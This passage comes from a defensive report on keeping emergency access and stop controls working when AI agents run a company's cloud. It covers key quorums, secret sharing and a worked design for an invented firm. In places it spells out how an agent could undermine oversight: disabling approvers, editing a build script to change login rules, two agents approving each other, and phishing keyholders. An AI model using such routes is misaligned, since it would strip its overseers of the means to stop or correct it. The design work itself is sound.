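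An agent could also use an approval rule to block changes. If there are only two or three approvers, disabling their accounts stops every change that needs approval. Intune refuses a new request for an object while another is pending, so an agent could file a request first and delay the rescuers' change to that object until somebody rejects the agent's request. Removing the approver group's role in Intune would work more slowly, because Intune periodically removes approvers whose group has no role.

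Microsoft therefore advises customers to prepare a break-glass route for urgent changes and to review its use afterwards. In Intune, one emergency account is not enough, because even a Global Administrator's requests need another administrator's approval. The company could add both emergency accounts to the approver group, so that two people with keys from separate safes can request and approve a change without any of the usual administrators. By default, both accounts then need an Intune licence, which is easy to overlook for accounts that nobody normally uses. The regular test should include one account approving a request from the other, but nobody should ever have to wait for an approval to stop an agent.

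## Keys held by several people: the internet's root key and a lost election key

Intune's approval rule fails against an agent that can create an approver, because the company's directory determines who counts as one. An organisation can instead divide a key among several people, so that an agent would have to obtain something from each of them. A quorum rule, written k-of-n, requires any k of the n holders to act together. The best-documented quorum protects the top level of DNS, the internet's naming system.

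### Two sites and 21 keyholders

Attackers can forge DNS answers, so some domain owners sign theirs with a system called DNSSEC. To check a signature, a computer traces it up to the root zone, the list at the top of DNS, and ends at a single key that it already trusts. Anyone with a copy of this root key could make forged answers pass the check.

IANA, a function of the internet coordinating body ICANN, keeps the root key at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. It stores the key in hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key without revealing it. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, each site's ceremony room has two safes, and a different member of staff opens each one. The first contains the modules. The second contains locked deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the modules. Outside volunteers called cryptographic officers hold the keys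 to those boxes.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate a module. No officer may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. About four times a year, officers and staff hold a ceremony on camera, following a published script to produce three months of signatures. IANA tries to have at least four officers there in case one cannot take part.

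If every module is lost, a separate quorum can decrypt the backups. Seven more volunteers hold smart cards with parts of the decryption key, and any five are enough. The higher threshold makes sense because these volunteers keep their own cards, whereas IANA stores the officers' cards at the two sites. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 21 holders and twelve reserves. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, holders are expected to attend an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after the announcement.

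The policy publishes the PIN for all the officers' smart cards, 11223344. Officers can look it up if they forget it, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The protection comes from the safes, the cameras and the number of people involved. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020), by the head of IANA, explains that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace a key it knows was misused.

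### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were about to fit a newer lock to one of the safes but could not open it. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off some of the lock's anti-burglary defences.

Davies says the team was unsure whether the staff member had got the combination wrong. Such locks impose a longer wait after each failed attempt. The officers also had flights home, so a long repair could have left the team without a quorum. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) lists the Virginia site as a fallback, but the deposit boxes there belong to seven other officers, who would have had to travel.

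The ceremony took place four days late, the first delay in ten years according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). The delay did no harm because the new signatures were for April to June, and IANA still had about six weeks before they were needed. Having seven officers did not protect against the failure of the one lock they all depended on. A company that keeps emergency keys in a safe should service the lock while its normal logins work.

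### A quorum that could not travel

The next ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. Three of that site's officers lived in the United States, but only two could attend. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options. The last was to stop signing the root zone and ask network operators worldwide to switch off their checks. If ICANN had done nothing, those checks would have started failing in July.

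ICANN moved the ceremony to California and held it with local staff. Four of the California officers sent their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident bags, each to a different employee. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that seven people were in the facility. The officers watched by video and could interrupt. Davies concluded that spreading the roles around the world, which makes collusion harder, is "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat.

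A month earlier, Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The objection was serious because, for that ceremony, ICANN's own employees controlled the secure facility, the safes and enough deposit-box keys to activate a module. Sealed bags and cameras could reveal misuse but not prevent it. ICANN could accept this because it can replace the root key. At a company whose emergency key can delete backups, detecting misuse would be a poor substitute for preventing it, since the data would be gone by the time anyone watched the recording.

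IANA (2026) reports that sixteen consecutive audits of the root key, including the one for 2020, found no exceptions. This is good evidence that staff follow the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules themselves are sound, because ICANN had revised them on 6 April 2020 to allow for a ceremony of this kind.

The staff also signed nine months of material instead of three, so they needed no further ceremony that year. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days and covers one set of keys, so a stolen signature is much less dangerous than a stolen root key. A company's keyholders could similarly sign an order in advance that does only one thing, such as revoking every agent's credentials, and one person could then use it without waiting for the others.

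Staff can bypass each quorum if its holders cannot come. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets them drill open the officers' deposit boxes on camera. If every module has failed and the recovery holders are unavailable, staff create a new root key, a drastic step because computers everywhere must be updated to trust it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the latest planned replacement took 21 months, from the new key's publication in January 2025 to its first use on 11 October 2026.

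IANA now plans to publish each successor key about two years before its planned use, so that it could take over sooner in an emergency. But IANA's policy requires copies of a new key to be at the existing sites before publication. The successor would therefore help if somebody worked out the current key, but might not help if both sites became unusable.

### The lost election key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not read the result of an election because one of three election committee members acting as trustees had irretrievably lost a private key. The election used Helios, a voting system that encrypts the ballots. Each trustee held part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three. *When your security is too secure*, a mailing-list post, reproduces the association's notice.

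The notice says all three were required so that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that a group of cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The rule prevented collusion but made each trustee a single point of failure, so an agent could have blocked the count by deleting just one file.

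The association annulled the election and arranged a rerun. Turner, reporting for the news site DIGIT, writes that it also replaced the trustee who had lost the key and resigned, adopted a 2-of-3 rule, and gave trustees clearer written procedures. Under the new rule, any two trustees together can read the votes, which the old rule was designed to prevent. The written procedures matter too, because the result would still be unreadable if two trustees lost their keys.

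The IACR's members could vote again, but a company that encrypts its only backup with a 3-of-3 key and loses one part cannot recover the data. Keys that protect data therefore need more spare holders than keys that only open an account.

### How secret sharing works

Secret sharing splits a secret into parts, called shares, so that any k of them reveal it and fewer than k reveal nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

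In a 2-of-3 example, suppose the secret is the number 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4, which gives the line y = 7 + 4x. The three holders receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The first and third holders can compare their numbers, see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, and follow it back to 7 at x = 0. A single holder knows only one point, which doesn't reveal the secret because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0.

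To require three holders, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a curve of degree k − 1 and gives each of the n holders one point on it. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so that to someone with too few shares, every possible secret is still equally likely.

The limit is therefore mathematical, and no directory role lets someone with two shares produce a third. The secret is vulnerable while it is being split or rejoined, because all of it is then in one place. If that place is a laptop with an agent on it, the agent can copy the secret and no longer needs the quorum. IANA generates its backup key inside a hardware module. In Helios, each trustee contributes a partial decryption, so the key is never rejoined.

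### The arithmetic of a quorum

Suppose each holder is available with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of the n holders are available is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For 2-of-3 with p = 0.9, exactly two holders are available with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and all three with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Together that makes 0.972.

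The same formula gives the chance that an attacker obtains a quorum if p is the probability that a holder is compromised. For illustration, the table assumes that each holder has a 90% chance of being available and a 1% chance of being compromised.

| Quorum | Enough holders available | Enough holders compromised | Shares an agent must destroy to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 1 in a million | 1 |
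| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 3 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 99.98% | 3.4 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 5-of-7 | 97.4% | 2 in a billion | 3 |

The IACR's original rule protected very well against theft but did badly on every other measure. Moving to 2-of-3 makes a compromise about 300 times more likely, but cuts the chance of a lockout from 27% to under 3%. IANA's 3-of-7 rule is better than 2-of-3 on every measure in the table, but it requires finding and training four more people. Its 5-of-7 recovery rule is about as available as 2-of-3 and far harder to compromise.

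These figures include everyone who holds a share, but only those who attend a ceremony count toward its quorum. If IANA invited only three officers, each 90% reliable, it would have a quorum 72.9% of the time. Inviting a fourth would raise that to 94.8%.

### When holders are not independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the holders fail independently. The officers' availability was not independent during the pandemic, which kept most of them at home at the same time. If there is a 5% chance that nobody can travel, a 3-of-7 quorum is available at most 95% of the time, however reliable each person is otherwise.

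The effect on compromise is worse. Let s be the probability of a single event that exposes every share. The chance of a compromised quorum becomes s + (1 − s)P, where P is the figure from the formula. With s at 1%, the risk for 3-of-7 rises about 300-fold, from 3.4 in 100,000 to about 1%. The risk for 5-of-7 is also about 1%, so a stricter quorum adds almost no protection. Even with s at 0.1%, the risk for 3-of-7 is about 30 times the figure in the table.

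An agent can easily cause that single event. If seven employees keep their shares in one company password manager, an agent that administers it can read or delete all seven. Separate vaults do not help much if the agent can reset every holder's account and sign in as each one. In both cases, the agent needs to succeed only once, even though the company has nominally divided the key among seven people. The password manager can also fail without any agent involved, as Google's did in 2012 while it held the combination to a safe.

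Holders can also all take instructions from the same source. In 2020, after weeks of open discussion, four officers mailed their keys because ICANN's staff asked them to. An agent with access to a company's email could send every holder a similar request, citing a plausible emergency. Before handing anything over, each holder should therefore phone a colleague they know, using a number that did not come from the message.

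A company can test whether its key shares are independent by listing every system and person that could expose or destroy two or more of them at once. IANA's ban on officers from ICANN and Verisign removes one shared risk, a common employer. Most companies will have to use their own staff, but they can choose people in different teams and towns, and keep the shares out of any system that a single administrator controls.

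### Paper, smart cards and hardware keys

An agent cannot read or delete a share that exists only on paper, but a person can copy it without leaving a trace, so tamper-evident bags are useful. Someone eventually has to type the share into a computer, which should be offline and have no agent on it.

A smart card is harder to copy, but it can stop working without anybody noticing. IANA asks its recovery holders each year to prove they still have their card and its sealed bag, and every five years they travel to a ceremony to have the card tested or updated. The yearly check would not detect a failed chip. *Wrong key for the CO2 room* (IMCA, 2021) describes a similar fault. A break-glass box beside a firefighting compartment held a key that did not fit the padlock, which an inspector who only looked through the glass would have missed.

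Cards also age along with the equipment that reads them. ICANN says an upgrade to new hardware modules forced it to generate a new root key, which helped delay the replacement. A company that puts shares on cards should store a working reader with them and issue new cards before it retires the old equipment.

Hardware security keys usually hold a login credential, not a share of a secret, so seven people with seven keys form a quorum only if some service counts their approvals. Requiring a physical touch stops an agent from using a holder's key, but an agent that controls the service can still lower the number of approvals required or add its own key to the list the service accepts.

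Secret sharing has no such list to edit, so it suits what a company needs when it can't trust its login service, such as the decryption key for an offline backup. It is too slow for stopping an agent. Even IANA's emergency timetable allows two to three days, which is tolerable for the root key only because the signatures already exist.

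## A worked design for a company whose agents run its cloud

A company needs several of these protections at once, such as a shared key for its offline backup and a much faster way to stop an agent. A gap between two of them can defeat both. This section uses an invented company, Tidewell, to show how to find such gaps. Tidewell has 250 people and sells timetable software to ferry operators.

Tidewell runs its software on Microsoft Azure, manages logins in Entra, and keeps a copy of its backups with a second cloud provider. Three agents do most of the routine work. The deployment agent writes and releases code, the permissions agent adds staff to groups and gives them roles in Azure, and the repair agent restarts machines and changes settings when something breaks.

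The company has already followed the usual advice on emergency accounts. It has two, both in a restricted container and exempt from every login rule. Their hardware keys are in safes at two offices. No agent is a Global Administrator or a Privileged Role Administrator, and the emergency accounts appear nowhere in the agents' permissions.

### A graph of what the agents can reach

A list of permissions shows what an agent can do in one step, but an agent can take many steps. Tidewell therefore draws a graph in which every account, program and system is a point, and each link records what one point can do to another or needs from it.

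Tidewell stores its login rules in a file. When somebody changes the file, the deployment pipeline, an automated system that tests and releases code, runs a small settings program that copies the rules into Entra. Only people may edit the file, so the rules look safe from the agents. The graph includes these links:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment agent | can deploy code to | Pipeline |
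| Pipeline | can read the secret of | Settings program |
| Settings program | can change | Login rules |
| Permissions agent | can grant | Ordinary groups; Azure roles, including Owner |
| Owner role | can change | Alert rule |
| Repair agent | can reset | Virtual machines; database passwords |
| Both emergency accounts | depend on | Login rules |
| Alarm | depends on | Alert rule |

Tidewell works out the agents' reach by following the "can" links outward from their credentials, one round at a time.

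| Round | What it adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agents' own credentials | The agents hold them |
| 1 | Pipeline, ordinary groups, Azure roles, virtual machines, database passwords | The agents have direct permissions |
| 2 | Settings program, alert rule | The pipeline can read the program's secret, and an Owner can edit the alert rule |
| 3 | Login rules | The settings program can change them |
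| 4 | Nothing | No unused links remain |

The emergency accounts never appear in the first calculation, so no agent can sign in to them. A second calculation uses the "depends on" links to check whether an agent can disable them. Tidewell lists everything the agents can change, then keeps adding whatever cannot work without something already on the list. If two things can replace each other, the calculation should count them as lost only when the agents can break both. The two emergency accounts are meant to be substitutes, but both depend on the login rules, which are on the list, so an agent can lock out both at once.

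The route is easy to miss because the deployment agent cannot edit the rules file. But the agent can edit the build script, the list of commands that the pipeline runs, and the script runs with the pipeline's rights. A new line in the script could read the settings program's secret and write a login rule without the exemption. An agent could do this by mistake, for example if it tried to fix a failed release by making the script reapply all the company's settings from an old template.

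If Tidewell required a person in an ordinary approver group to approve every change to the build script, the permissions agent could add itself to the group and approve the deployment agent's change. Neither agent could do this alone, so the calculation has to start from all the agents' credentials together.

Removing a link is safer than guarding it, and Tidewell can remove this one because it changes its login rules only about twice a month. It takes the rules out of the pipeline and deletes the settings program's credential. Two administrators now make the changes by hand on a workstation with no agent. The company also stops the permissions agent from granting the Owner role or any other role that can edit the alert rule.

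A computer can follow thousands of links quickly, but somebody has to find them first, and one missing link can make a dangerous agent look harmless. When staff are unsure whether a link exists, they should include it, because the worst result is a false alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends analysing agent systems as a whole because risks often come from interactions between components, not from a flaw in any one of them.

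### Four tests for the emergency path

Tidewell's emergency path has to pass four tests:

1. No agent reaches the emergency credential.
2. No agent can break anything the path needs at the moment of use.
3. Using the path requires a person with a physical object.
4. Any change that weakens the path takes effect only after a delay, and people hear of it at once on a channel that agents do not control.

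Tidewell passed the test on credentials from the start because the keys are in safes and no agent can reset the accounts, register a new key on them or manage the container that protects them.

The dependency test failed because of the login rules, and removing the settings program fixed that. Staff then walk through an imaginary emergency to find what else they would need. They discover that the office door opens with a badge and that the badge system runs on a machine the repair agent can restart, so they add a mechanical key. They also print the telephone numbers and remove the emergency workstation from the system that agents use to manage laptops.

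The emergency accounts pass the test on physical objects because signing in requires touching a hardware key. The control for stopping agents fails the test because on-call engineers use a script with a stored token, and any agent that can read the script can use the token too. Tidewell replaces the token with a hardware key for each engineer.

The test on delay is the hardest to pass, because a Global Administrator can change the login rules immediately. Tidewell can enforce a delay for its backups by locking their retention period. For the accounts and login rules, it relies on administrators to announce each change and wait 48 hours before making it. A person could ignore this procedure, but the agents cannot make these changes at all.

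A small program at the second provider enforces the announcement. Every five minutes it reads the login rules, the exempt group and the list of registered keys, and compares them with the last approved version. If anything differs, it calls two people. It also calls them if it cannot read the settings, so an agent cannot silence it by cutting off its access. The program has read-only access to Entra, and no agent has rights over its account.

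Some changes are hard to classify. Adding a spare key strengthens the path unless the key belongs to an agent, so additions wait 48 hours too. Removing a key weakens the path, but a lost key should stop working immediately, so Tidewell allows an immediate removal if at least one working key remains for each account.

### How long an undo period has to be

A delay is useful only if people can act before it ends. The undo period therefore has to be longer than the time to detect the problem, assemble the right people and carry out the repair:

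U > D + A + R

U is the undo period, D is the time to detect a harmful change, A is the time to assemble people, and R is the time to act. The same rule applies whether the change is delayed or takes effect at once but stays reversible.

| | Alarm telephones someone | Alert waits over a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 minutes | 60 hours |
| Assemble | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Act | 1 hour | 1 hour |
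| Total | 4 hours 15 minutes | 64 hours |
| 48-hour undo period | Ample, with almost 44 hours to spare | Fails by 16 hours |

The second column describes an alert that arrives by email at 6 p.m. on Friday and stays unread until 6 a.m. on Monday. The undo period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, twelve hours before anybody reads the alert. People need four hours to assemble and act, so somebody has to notice the alert within 44 hours.

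The calculation should use the slowest plausible times. An email sent at 6 p.m. before a four-day holiday might go unread until 9 a.m. on the fifth day, 111 hours later. The total would be 115 hours, or nearly five days. A seven-day undo period would cover this, but the company would have to store deleted data for longer.

The company should treat an undo period as zero if an agent can cut it short. For example, Entra keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, but that doesn't protect against an agent that can permanently delete them sooner. Undo periods differ between systems, so the company has to check each one. No undo period helps if an agent has published customers' data.

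### The order of work in an emergency

Suppose the alarm signals a change to the exempt group that nobody at Tidewell made. An on-call engineer carries out the first two steps alone, and then two people with keys from the safes take over.

1. *Stop new agent credentials.* The engineer disables the agents' identities and the service that issues their tokens. If the engineer ended the sessions first, an agent could request a new token seconds later. In the same step the engineer locks the databases against deletion, using a role that can add locks but not remove them, because the intruder at Code Spaces began deleting after seeing the staff's first move.
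2. *End live sessions.* The engineer revokes existing tokens and shuts down the machines the agents run on. Some systems may still accept an old token. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of stale "allow" decisions, which occur when software checks an agent's rights only at start-up. If Tidewell's tokens last an hour, responders should assume for the next hour that an agent may still be able to act.
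3. *Verify the state independently.* The two responders compare the directory with the approved copy at the second provider and read the logs stored there. They restore one backup to a separate location to check that it works. They also list the tasks that the agents were doing, since stopping an agent partway through a database change can leave the data inconsistent.
4. *Restore.* They repair the emergency path first, then the login rules and groups, and then the data. Restoring the data first would take hours, during which a faulty login rule could still lock them out.
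5. *Replace used secrets.* Staff replace every secret that the agents could have read, whether or not the logs show that they did. The reach calculation supplies the list. Doing this earlier could hand the new secrets to an agent that still had access. They also replace any emergency secret that somebody typed into a computer, such as the key to the offline backup.

This order works whether an agent has made a mistake, been hijacked or pursued an unwanted aim. If an attacker has copied an agent's token to another computer, disabling the agent's identity prevents the attacker from renewing the token. Tidewell then brings the agents back one at a time, with read-only access at first.

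### Drills, cost and the agents' part in upkeep

Every three months, on a date the rest of the staff do not know, two people fetch a key, sign in, and check that the alarm reaches someone. Twice a year, Tidewell turns off the agents and the normal login for an afternoon, and staff have to release code, change a permission, and repair a fault by hand. At least one drill a year starts on a Saturday night. Tidewell replaces the estimates in the timing rule with the measured times.

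AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, a page of advice for companies that use agents, recommends a similar schedule, in which staff talk through the written procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year outside the live system. A copy of the live system is a sensible place to practise deletions, but it probably won't have the same badge reader or telephone network. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of safeguards, includes a control for deliberately disrupting a system, on the grounds that this can reveal unexpected dependencies. Tidewell practises destructive steps on a copy, but uses the real keys, doors and telephones.

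Once a year, the company also gives a test agent the same rights as its real agents, in a copy of the directory, and tells it to lock out the emergency accounts. If the agent succeeds, the graph is missing a link. If it fails, that is some evidence that the graph is complete, but a more capable model or a longer attempt might have found a route.

The equipment is cheap. At invented but plausible prices, Tidewell might spend $4,000 once on keys, safes and two laptops, and $8,000 a year on storage and telephone alarms at the second provider. Drills and graph upkeep might take 272 hours a year, or $27,200 at $100 an hour. Paying two people $500 each per weekend to be available would add $52,000 a year, about 60% of the yearly total of $87,200.

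If Tidewell already has engineers on call at weekends, they can also respond to these alarms at little extra cost. The company could instead save that money by setting a seven-day undo period and reading alerts on Monday. It could still recover the deleted data, but its customers might have no service all weekend, and an agent could keep doing damage.

Tidewell doesn't let agents maintain or test the path. People install updates on the emergency workstation. Automatic checks are valuable, but a fixed program can run them. If an agent tested the path every night, its attempts would look like the misuse the alarm is meant to catch.

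Agents may suggest links that staff have missed in the graph, because a wrong suggestion only creates work. They may not remove links or edit the program that does the calculation. The finished graph stays at the second provider, where agents cannot read it, because it would show a hijacked agent which routes to try.

### Eight months with tightly limited agents

This work may seem excessive if a company can limit its agents so tightly that they rarely cause an emergency. The best evidence for that view comes from Microsoft. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months in which more than 20 agents helped to run network infrastructure across hundreds of data centres. It reports that there were no unauthorised changes and that the controls blocked all 47 detected attempts by agents to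 gain more rights.

Each agent acts for a particular person and can never do more than that person could. The system checks every request at five levels:

- whether the identity may use the platform at all
- which tools it may use
- which operations it may perform with each tool
- which values it may enter, so that a rule can exclude live systems, for example
- the circumstances, such as only during an incident and on at most ten devices

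To change core infrastructure, an agent must request a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Agents cannot start a request for approval from several people. The system refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations, so the limits apparently caused little disruption.

Tidewell could copy much of this. Its permissions agent could use a playbook that adds staff only to project groups on a fixed list, so the agent could not add anyone to the approver group. The playbook's code would have to be stored where the deployment agent cannot edit it.

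The results are still weaker evidence against emergency access than they appear. Eight months is a short time to observe rare events. If unauthorised changes happened at random once a year on average, about half of all eight-month periods would have none (e^(−8/12) ≈ 0.51). The count also covers only changes that broke the rules, so it would not include an agent that asked for a permitted playbook on the wrong device. The scale is uncertain too, since the paper's summary mentions thousands of operations a day and its results table gives 450.

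The limits also leave room for a route like Tidewell's. The paper describes agents as read-only by default, but its full list of permissions lets them write to corporate and software development systems, subject to each tool's rules. The access policies are files in a code repository, and an approved change takes effect in under 30 seconds, which is convenient but would fail Tidewell's test on delay. Whether an agent could widen its own rights depends on who can edit those files and who counts as a reviewer, and the graph is meant for checking this.

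Another weakness, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person an agent acts for must have an active session. This is a problem at night, when a repair agent is especially useful. A company might get around it by leaving an administrator's session open, but the agent would then have that person's rights with nobody watching.

Microsoft's team kept emergency access alongside tight limits on its agents. People can connect directly to a network device only through a break-glass procedure, and agents cannot do so at all. Outages can also happen without an agent, as they did at Facebook and Railway. Tight limits should make emergencies rarer and the emergency path easier to protect, because the agents can reach less. If a company's agents cannot write to anything, ordinary emergency accounts with regular tests are probably enough. Tidewell's agents exist to make changes, so it needs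 the rest of the design.

### What official guidance requires

AWS uses "break-glass" in a narrower sense, for procedures that keep a business running by hand when its agents fail or misbehave. It recommends ranking the processes that depend on agents, writing manual instructions for each, and keeping offline copies somewhere that doesn't depend on the agents' infrastructure. This keeps the instructions available during an outage, but an agent with write access there could still edit them.

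AWS also lists the required access credentials as part of each set of instructions. Recording which safe holds the key would be safer. AWS's example triggers, such as an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, suit agents that have broken down. An agent that successfully deletes a database may produce no errors, so Tidewell also needs triggers based on what has changed.

Several controls in NIST's catalogue match Tidewell's design. One requires two people to agree before anybody deletes backups, though the organisation chooses which backups it covers. Another separates the staff who manage access from those who manage audit records. NIST also describes out-of-band channels, which include physically separate networks and the post. It warns that requiring two people's authorisation carries a risk when safety depends on an immediate response, which supports letting one engineer stop the agents.

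Tidewell should label its permanent accounts "accounts of last resort", NIST's term for accounts that stay available. NIST uses "emergency account" for a short-term account that staff create during a crisis, and one of its controls automatically disables or removes such accounts after a set time. If Tidewell called its permanent accounts "emergency accounts", a compliance program or an agent applying the control by name could remove them by mistake.

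NIST is still working on guidance specifically for agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, lists single agents and groups of agents among its planned subjects. By October 2026, the project had released an outline only for predictive AI.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14*, is law, but it covers only high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article does not mention backups or emergency accounts, but it requires oversight to be effective, and a stop button that the system could disable would hardly meet that standard. Its requirement that two people confirm a result applies to certain biometric identification systems, not to deletions.

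Tidewell's agents would probably fall outside the article, because timetable software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A company that runs data centres might be covered, because the list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The duties for listed systems start on 2 December 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records the June 2026 vote to postpone them.

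The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, comes closest to Tidewell's design, although it is advice, not law. It recommends human approval for system resets and for deleting important records, with people, not the agent, deciding when approval is needed. It also recommends that agents have no write access to logs and that organisations test their procedures for containing a compromised agent. The guidance puts reversibility ahead of efficiency, which supports paying for a longer undo period.

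Two of the guidance's recommendations need strengthening. It tells organisations to stop agents from changing their own privileges, but Tidewell's permissions agent could open the route to the login rules by approving another agent's script. The ban should therefore cover any change that expands what the agents can reach together. For high-stakes actions, the guidance recommends agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. The agents' agreement adds little if they run on the same model, so the person should check the action as carefully as if no agent had approved it.
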